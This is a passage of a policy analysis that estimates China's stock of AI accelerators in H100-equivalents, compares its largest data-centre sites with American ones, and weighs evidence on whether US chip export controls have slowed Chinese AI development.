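ChinaTalk's calculation starts with 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance. If chips in service are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for these uses. Training needs another 128,000, based on about 298 million H100e-hours a year and clusters that run for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation. The total is about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are doing anything at a given moment, and divides the total by that share to get 2.8 million H100e.

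The match is weak evidence, because the 20 per cent figure is close to a guess. At 10 per cent the estimate would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and training clusters between runs. The number working at a given moment would be the 237,000 serving users plus an average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's answer.

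The 558,000 figure deserves more weight because it does not depend on the 20 per cent. It still includes guesses, such as 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. It supports the view that China has at least hundreds of thousands of H100e, but we can't determine from the demand side whether the total is 1.4 million or 2.8 million.

### Other totals in other units

CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. These figures count individual chips rather than H100e, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports and domestic chips add up to about 4.4 million, but the two totals are close mostly by coincidence. CSIS expected 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's number, and 1.9 million Ascends, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.25 million.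 CSIS also left out the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which had sold about 1.2 million accelerators by ChinaTalk's count. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, CSIS's 4.6 million chips would equal about 1.9 million H100e.

Shares of computing power show a wider gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one, though the ratio stated in its text is roughly ten to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70 per cent.

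Most of the difference between the estimates comes from what each one includes. The 5 per cent covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled and rented chips. In ChinaTalk's count, the chips from those three companies add up to about 1.2 million H100e, or 6 per cent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Adding chips from smaller Chinese makers, smuggled chips and rentals raises China's share to about 14 per cent.

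The Chinese government publishes the country's total AI computing power in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. The total was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to Zhou and Zhao (周 and 赵, 2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* ("China's AI computing power reaches 2,592 EFLOPS"). The June total was 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits, according to Zhou and Tang (周 and 唐, 2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* ("China's AI computing power reaches 2,185 EFLOPS"). An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so if the September figure uses the same precision, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official total for the end of 2025 that converts to about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million without rentals.

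The official series jumps oddly in late 2025. Zhou and Zhao's growth rate of 146 per cent implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so capacity would have grown by some 540,000 H100e in the last three months of the year. That is about as much computing power as Huawei produced in all of 2025. Data centres may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or the government may have changed what it counts.

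Comparisons in EFLOPS can be far off when the figures use different precisions. CSIS calculated that five American developers would have 30 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as China's national computing network aimed to have by 2025. It credited each H100 with 4,000 trillion operations per second, the advertised 8-bit speed for sparse data. If China's target was measured in ordinary 16-bit operations, as the June figure presumably is, the ratio was about seven.

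### What 2026 added

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e each, his median is about 800,000 H100e. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60 per cent of that and Chinese-made Ascends about 25 per cent. Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad, would provide the rest. He did not count rented chips.

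His forecast was badly wrong about the mix of Nvidia and Chinese-made chips. It implies about 480,000 H200s, but Nvidia's reported sales to China suggest deliveries of 39,000 to 120,000. It also implies about 200,000 H100e of Chinese-made Ascends, while Epoch AI estimates production of all Ascends at 880,000 H100e. By July, Chinese-made chips had passed half of the domestic market (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

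The actual total may turn out higher than Grunewald's estimate, though probably within his interval. Ascends, other Chinese accelerators and H200s together should add about 1.2 million H100e in 2026, not counting smuggled chips. The official figures rose by about a million between December and September. Grunewald had expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, but Huawei found a way to make the 950PR without it. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington would have let in. If 600,000 of them are in Hong Kong, Grunewald misjudged Chinese import policy rather than how many Nvidia would send.

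The Institute for Progress estimated the total for the end of 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, according to Jeong (정, 2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* ("46% of China's AI computing power depends on Nvidia chips"). CSIS's figure of 4.6 million, which counts chips, matches only by chance. The institute attributes 24 per cent of its total to rentals and 22 per cent to smuggling, or about a million H100e each. Its estimate fits the others fairly well, since adding 1.2 million for 2026 to ChinaTalk's total and raising smuggling to the institute's level gives about 4.6 million. The institute expected 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if the trend before the November rule on remote access continued.

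### The largest fleets

ByteDance probably has the largest fleet of any Chinese company. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity delivered in China. If it also had a fifth of the accelerators that Chinese companies own, it would have about 360,000 H100e. Its actual share of accelerators could be quite different, because many of those data centres hold ordinary servers. ByteDance also rents perhaps 150,000 H100e from American cloud companies, and more in Southeast Asia.

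Huawei's campuses at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Wuhu, in eastern China, together hold about 286,000 accelerators, or about 134,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). DeepSeek has much less computing power. Its reported fleet of early 2025 would grow to only about 105,000 H100e even with the planned data centre that TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes.

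Each of these companies has far less computing power than the largest American owners. Google alone had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all the accelerators in China. Google rents many of them to other companies.

### The largest sites

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Epoch AI, which looks for large data centres in satellite images, counted the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat they could remove to work out the electrical power of the servers inside. It then assumed that each building was filled with the accelerators Huawei had been selling four months before that building opened.

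The images cannot show which chips are inside, and the type of chip greatly affects estimates of computing power. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, although its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. Epoch had assumed that all the chips were 910Cs, but it now lists about 84,000 H20s and about 89,000 Ascends of three kinds. Wuhu therefore has more accelerators than Horinger but a third less computing power.

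| Site | Company | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei | 53,000 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | Envision | 48,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 818,000 |
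| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |

The comparison with American sites, which uses Epoch AI's figures for them, goes out of date quickly. Cottier and Bye wrote on 12 November that Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. With the newer figure, the ratio is 18.

The largest Chinese site belongs to the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it runs entirely on 910Cs, which would mean it has about 160,000 of them. Colossus 2 provides 12 times as much computing power as the VNET site and uses less than six times as much electricity.

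Epoch AI estimates that only 118 megawatts of server capacity is running at Envision's Ulanqab campus, where the company plans 2 gigawatts. But Envision says the campus can produce more AI output than any other single data centre in the world, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

China could build bigger sites quickly, but getting enough good chips to fill them is harder. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in less than a year. They count 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in accelerators. Officials reported in July that equipment filled only 71 per cent of China's data-centre racks.

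Epoch AI projects that VNET's site will reach the equivalent of 388,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2027, which looks optimistic. If VNET used Huawei's 910Cs, the expansion would take about 350,000 more chips, but Huawei can probably make only about 430,000 910Cs in all of 2026 before it runs out of foreign memory. With the weaker 950DT, the expansion would take about 530,000 chips.

A Chinese company may already have a larger cluster abroad. Grunewald forecast that ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia would reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e, five times as many as at VNET's site.

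### Can all the chips at a site work together?

The chips at a large site don't necessarily form one large cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network connects their chips. VNET says its Ulanqab campus handles training but doesn't say how many chips the campus can use for one job.

The biggest reported training run on Chinese chips is by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs or 910Cs, the cluster was equivalent to between 17,000 and 38,000 H100s.

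Manufacturers are promising more. In October, Sugon showed hardware for a system that can link more than 100,000 domestic accelerators (Wang and Ma, 2026, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*). Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators. If those are all 950s, they amount to 128,000 H100e, about as much as VNET's whole site.

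### Does concentration matter more than the total?

CSIS argues that China needs only enough accelerators in one place for at least one developer to match the best American models, so the national total is the wrong measure. China doesn't need as many accelerators as the United States, it says, just as a nuclear power doesn't need as many warheads as its rival to deter it. CSIS took xAI's 100,000 GPUs in Memphis as the standard and thought China could already build a cluster that size, and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected this approach to fail in the long run, once a single model needed millions of chips.

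The evidence since then supports the first part. VNET's site passed 100,000 accelerators around November 2025. But no known site in China has reached 300,000, and American companies are well past 500,000 H100e.

China as a whole has enough chips for a much larger cluster. Half a million H100e would be little more than a quarter of what its companies owned in spring 2026. CSIS expected Beijing to pool the chips, but there is little sign of that so far, as VNET's site holds about 7 per cent of the total. CSIS also warned that China might hide large clusters in industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, so a search for data centres could miss some.

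The chips are scattered partly because so many companies want them. Blablová and Rahman describe an industry split between dozens of developers, whose competition Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War". Each developer also needs chips to serve its users, and can't lend those chips to a competitor's training run without turning users away.

The chips are also hard to combine. Smuggling and changes in the US rules have left Chinese buyers with at least six Nvidia models. ChinaTalk lists nine Chinese makers other than Huawei with known sales and specifications. Their accelerators total 1.2 million, almost as many as Huawei's, but average only about 0.17 H100e each. In training, chips usually have to finish each step together, so fast ones wait for slow ones unless engineers divide the work carefully. Chips from different makers also need different software.

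Beijing's national computing network does not solve this. Zhou and Tang report that China has built more than 70 high-capacity data links around its computing hubs in two years. Such links can send a job to wherever chips are free. CSIS compares the network to an electrical grid, but different chips are not interchangeable the way power from different plants is. A job written for 10,000 H800s cannot simply continue on 10,000 Ascends in another province. CSIS notes reports that Chinese developers already train across several data centres, but it thinks doing so at scale would require technical breakthroughs.

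RAND draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It compares computing power to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still build one excellent product but can't build many different products or large quantities. RAND therefore expected China to match individual American models. It saw total computing power as the real American advantage, because the total limits how many models a country can develop at once and how widely it can use them. CSIS's measure is better for Amodei's worry about who builds the most powerful system, while RAND's total is better for judging how much a country can do with AI after developing it.

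Amodei's limit of tens of thousands fared differently at each level:

| Level | What China had by late 2026 | Did "tens of thousands" hold? | Has China reached a million H100e? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | At least 1.8 million H100e owned, plus about a million rented | Failed. Legal purchases alone had passed 200,000 H100e by October 2023. | Yes |
| Company | ByteDance probably has several hundred thousand H100e; Huawei has about 134,000 at two sites | Failed for the largest companies. It held for DeepSeek in early 2025, if the reports were right. Unknown for most others. | None known |
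| Cluster | 123,000 H100e at the largest known site in China; possibly more in a rented cluster abroad | Failed around the end of 2025 if a whole site counts as one cluster. Unknown for chips working on a single job. | None known |

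## Were the controls meant to matter by 2025, and have they had an effect since?

US officials wanted the chip controls to take effect in October 2022, but the first rule let Nvidia keep selling China nearly equivalent chips for another year. Since then Chinese companies have fallen further behind American ones in computing power and data centre spending, but their models have kept up much better than their hardware.

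### The argument from delay

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 led commentators to call the controls a failure. Lennart Heim, who led research on computing power at RAND, and Sihao Huang, who had written about Chinese AI policy, replied that it was too early to judge. They dated the first real limits on chips to October 2023, when the United States stopped sales of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese companies were still using data centres they had built before the restrictions, and Heim and Huang expected the controls to face their first real test when those companies had to upgrade or expand.

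A ban on sales works slowly because it leaves buyers with the chips they already own. Suppose two countries each have 200,000 accelerators, and one can buy no more while the other doubles its stock every year. The second country has twice as many after one year and eight times as many after three. The first country can still do everything it could before, so its models may look competitive for some time.

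The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argued that the controls had "not yet had an opportunity to fully bite" because new chips take two to three years to develop and reach customers. Counting from October 2023, the controls should have taken full effect between late 2025 and late 2026. Gregory Allen of CSIS expected the greatest effects to come as AI computing grew tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. At the growth rate he cited, 4.6 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so computing would have reached the first of these levels around September 2026 and would reach the second in early 2028.

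AI companies typically used 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to run models rather than train them. Heim and Huang therefore also predicted that a company with too few chips might still manage one impressive training run, but would struggle to serve many users or to generate artificial text for training its next model.

### What officials said they wanted

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were "never really designed to prevent" a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. His claim is about the number of chips, not when the controls would take effect. If it also means that officials did not expect the controls to change who had chips in 2024 and 2025, the officials' own statements contradict it.

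The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the first rules as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. It cited military uses and human rights abuses as the reasons. The chip controls took effect two weeks later, and the announcement didn't mention any later date or say how many chips would be acceptable for China to have.

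Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security adviser, set out the broader goal in a speech three weeks before the rules were issued. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. BIS repeated the phrase in its public briefing on the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The US lead can grow even while China gets more chips every year, so China's rising total does not by itself show that this policy failed. But Sullivan did not say how large a lead would count as success.

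Officials also had an immediate effect in mind. Government sources told Allen that they had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed within the limits. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It made the A800 by blowing some of these fuses on A100s. (The H800 took some redesign as well.)

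Former officials told Allen that the government had recognised the problem by December 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, dates that recognition to a month after the rule came out. The government didn't fix the problem until October 2023. The delay was therefore a mistake, as Lin and Heim acknowledge. It helps explain how DeepSeek could train V3, but it isn't evidence that the controls were working as intended.

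When the government tightened the rules in 2023, it again wanted results soon. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rules also aimed to counter Chinese development of frontier AI that could improve weapons. DeepSeek released a near-frontier model fifteen months later, so the controls had not achieved that aim by early 2025.

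### What the argument predicted

Some people who argue that the controls' effects will come later gave no date by which they would admit failure, so they could defend the policy indefinitely. But they did make predictions that we can now check, at least partly.

| Source | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The gap between DeepSeek's computing power and that of American developers would "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters | A similar or smaller gap by late 2026 |
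| Heim and Huang | Chinese companies would find it hard to upgrade and expand their data centres | Expansion at the American pace |
| Heim and Huang | If the next models needed 100,000 chips for training, Chinese frontier development would suffer significantly | Chinese developers keeping up with models of that size |
| Foundation for American Innovation | The American lead in hardware would become clear and keep growing as China's stockpiled chips aged | A steady or shrinking lead |

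All of these predictions could come true even though the controls failed to keep China below hundreds of thousands of accelerators. China passed that level before most of the predictions were made public.

### Clusters and spending

Amodei's prediction about clusters looks right. DeepSeek's reported fleet in early 2025 had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, an eighth of what xAI's Colossus had after expanding to 200,000 chips. Colossus 2 now has about 14 times the computing power DeepSeek would have after finishing its planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, assuming DeepSeek has bought nothing else. The largest known site in China is about a twelfth the size of Colossus 2.

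Chinese companies still expanded. VNET's site has more than 100,000 accelerators, and official figures for national computing power rose by the equivalent of about a million H100s in the first nine months of 2026. Companies also rented accelerators that they could not buy. If ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia is as large as Grunewald forecast, Colossus 2 has less than two and a half times its computing power. So the hardware gap that Amodei predicted is much wider inside China than for the Chinese companies that could rent abroad.

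Spending shows a similar change. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones, according to Allen. McGuire reports that by December 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He attributes China's low spending mainly to a lack of chips.

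The timing makes it hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, and American companies then began spending far more on AI for reasons unrelated to the controls. In early 2025 four of them announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in a year, nearly 50 per cent more than the year before. Even if Chinese spending had grown at its old pace, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would have risen sharply. Chinese companies' investment figures may also leave out the rent they pay to foreign data centres.

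But a lack of money doesn't explain why Goldman Sachs expected Chinese spending to stay roughly flat. In January 2025 China announced a plan to invest a trillion yuan (about $139 billion) in AI data centres. Customers wanted more chips than they could get, and some paid smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price. McGuire is therefore probably right about why Chinese companies spend so little, though the controls can't explain the whole sevenfold difference.

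### What Chinese companies say they lack

In July 2024, well before DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed bans on advanced chips instead. He also said that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power for comparable results, with one doubling due to learning less from the same data and the other to a separate disadvantage. Heim and Huang present this as a fourfold shortage of chips, while Allen attributes it to the H800's weaknesses. Neither reading fits well, because Liang was describing how much computing DeepSeek needed to reach a given result, which depends on its methods as well as its chips.

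The clearest technical statement came in December 2025, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that the company's model knew less about the world than leading American models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. DeepSeek planned to use more computing power in the first stage of training, when a model learns most of its facts from large amounts of text. The paper lists two other weaknesses, which it does not attribute to computing power: the model needed to write more text to reach an equally good answer, and it did worse on complex tasks. McGuire cites the paper as evidence for a broader claim, that computing power is DeepSeek's single biggest constraint.

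Larger companies reported problems in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that both companies also warned they might have to cut their expansion plans.

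Heim and Huang had predicted this, but the October 2023 rule may not be the main cause. Tencent and Alibaba gave their warnings in the month when Washington restricted remote access and Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China. That suggests rented chips had been making up for much of the shortage until then. Beijing was also keeping out H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. Companies have reasons to complain of a shortage, since doing so gives them an excuse for late models and may help persuade Beijing to approve more imports.

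Chinese companies can be short of chips while many chips in the country sit idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused. Many are in medium-sized data centres that are too unreliable to run large models for the public, and some belong to state companies that have managed them badly. The controls may have added to this waste by leading officials to believe that every state company needed AI chips, though the evidence for that is weak.

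### Have Chinese models fallen further behind?

In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. That December, DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then four months old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the next model matched the best closed models on many reasoning tests but still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in knowledge of the world. DeepSeek had planned to close that gap with more computing power but had not managed to.

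The forecast for late 2026 is slightly worse. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which is within the range Amodei gave nearly two years earlier. The lag in months has not clearly grown so far, although the gap in clusters has.

If models are improving faster than before, a lag of the same number of months can mean a larger difference in ability. American companies also keep some of their best models private, as Heim and Huang noted, so public tests can make the lag look smaller than it is. Chinese developers have also had help that does not depend on chips. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger American one, a method called distillation, which saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. In November 2026 American companies were trying hard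 to stop this while Washington was restricting access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese models do fall behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether the chip restrictions or the efforts to stop distillation were responsible.

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have made it harder to offer them to many users. That conclusion still fits the evidence. The controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but their models have stayed within a year of the best American ones.

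### How many chips would China have bought?

Nvidia's sales before the controls give a rough idea of how many accelerators China would have had without them. China then provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's revenue. Chip companies sold accelerators totalling roughly 20 million H100e worldwide between 2022 and 2025. If China had bought the same share of those, it would have received 4 to 5 million. In spring 2026 its companies owned about 1.8 million, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. By this estimate, the controls reduced China's stock by between two and three million H100e.

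That is probably too high, because American companies increased their spending so much that China's share would have shrunk anyway. But it would have had to shrink a lot for the controls to make no difference. Nine per cent of world sales would have been enough to give China 1.8 million H100e from foreign companies alone. Including the million or so that Chinese companies rent raises that threshold to 14 per cent. Both thresholds should be lower, because Huawei and others would have made some accelerators even without the controls.

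The controls also affected how many chips American companies could buy. Allen points out that from 2022 Nvidia had more customers than chips, so most of the chips it sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers. If a million chips had gone to Chinese companies instead of American ones, the difference between the two countries' totals would have changed by two million. This holds only while chips are scarce, since a large Chinese market would also have given TSMC a reason to expand.

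Restrictions on chipmaking machines may have mattered more than those on chips. China would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This scenario assumes several years of heavy state investment and good engineering, so it is much more speculative than an estimate of what Nvidia would have sold. But it matters for claims about what China would have had "without controls", because a world without the 2022 chip rules would still have had the 2019 machine restrictions.

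### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won on its own. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the market in 2025. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 per cent in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50 per cent.

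CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the best account of how this happened. For decades Beijing had urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. In 2014 and 2015 it began a programme that has cost an estimated $150 billion in public money. The programme aimed to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025 but reached about 30 per cent. Once companies feared that Washington could cut them off at any time, they had their own reason to accept weaker Chinese products. Chinese suppliers held 10 to 15 per cent of the country's market for chipmaking machines before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

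This is good evidence that the controls changed what Chinese companies buy, but weaker evidence that they increased the number of accelerators China has. Huawei's market share rises whenever Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Since 2025 Huawei has had more orders than it can fill. Memory and manufacturing limit its output, and the controls restrict both. New customers give Huawei money for research and factories, but it needs years to turn that money into chips.

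The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different periods. Amodei was concerned with the years up to 2030. The CSIS study accepts that the controls slowed China's use of large AI models in the short run, but warns that the advantage may not last. A stronger Huawei in 2035 is an acceptable result of the controls if Amodei is right about when the most powerful AI will arrive. Otherwise, the United States may have given up a market for an advantage of only a few years.

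Nvidia has a lot to gain from the critics' argument. China used to account for at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue. A fifth of the latest quarter's total would be more than $21 billion, compared with licensed sales in China of $2.4 billion. Huang's interest does not make him wrong, and supporters of the controls include Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. But the evidence is much stronger for Huang's claim that Nvidia's absence strengthened Huawei than for the suggestion that Nvidia's return would weaken it. The Asia Society predicts the opposite, that selling American chips to China would free Huawei's scarce accelerators for export.

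### Beijing's limits blur the comparison

Nvidia's sales in China no longer show the effect of the American controls alone. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s there because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. Beijing had told companies to avoid American chips unless they were absolutely necessary. Decisions in both Washington and Beijing therefore contributed to Nvidia's fall from 40 per cent of the market towards 8 per cent, and to the shortages that Tencent and Alibaba describe.

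The controls may have led Beijing to block Nvidia's chips. Beijing had wanted Chinese chips for years before 2022 without blocking Nvidia's, and the CSIS study describes the present policy as a way to escape American pressure. If so, critics can fairly attribute some of Nvidia's lost sales to the controls, even where Beijing did the blocking. Supporters can reply that Beijing is now choosing to make the shortage worse.

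For the same reason, we can't infer what would have happened without controls from what happens when Washington relaxes them. If the United States had never restricted chips, Chinese companies would probably have gone on buying millions of dollars' worth from Nvidia every day. But when Washington offered them the H200 in 2026, about 600,000 ended up waiting in Hong Kong. If Washington lifted the remaining controls while Beijing kept its own limits, Chinese companies might therefore buy fewer chips from Nvidia than Huang hopes or McGuire fears.

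### Does scarcity produce better algorithms?

The other version of the backfire argument is about efficiency. John Villasenor argued for Brookings in January 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that DeepSeek's engineers had found ways to need fewer chips because they could not simply add more. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train a version of Llama 3 that performed no better.

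The controls probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on, since several of its techniques are especially useful on chips with slow links, such as the H800. But this doesn't show that the controls made China's AI better overall, because American companies were also pursuing efficiency. Lin and Heim add that if a shortage of computing power were good for innovation, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that have invested more than $500 million in AI chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips.

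Lin and Heim believe that scarcity slows research because engineers can run fewer experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how much computing power such research has needed. He listed 36 advances that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in the first stage of training. For each advance, he estimated the total number of operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware used.

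Many of the advances had needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used eight chips whose combined peak speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A quarter of the advances needed almost no computation to check, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. One of these still required hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because it was a method for spreading work over many chips. Barnett also found that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have made about half of the advances.

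Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. He found that the hardware typically required for such progress was roughly doubling each year and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. DeepSeek's reported fleet was already about 24 times that size in early 2025, which supports his conclusion as far as existing hardware goes.

But Barnett's estimates leave out much of the work. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and a method that succeeds on a small model may need a much larger and more expensive test before a company will rely on it. Barnett also left out secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the later stages of training, where developers have since spent much more computing power on teaching models to reason. He counted every advance equally, so the half that needed more than eight H100s could have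 contributed most of the improvement. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed smaller experiments, so some of the advances he ruled out might still have happened.

The study is good evidence against the idea that China will run out of algorithmic ideas for lack of chips. But it gives Villasenor little support, because Barnett measured how much computing power researchers had used, not whether having less made them more inventive. He also did not examine what it takes to train a leading model or to run one for hundreds of millions of people, the uses for which Chinese companies say they are short of chips.
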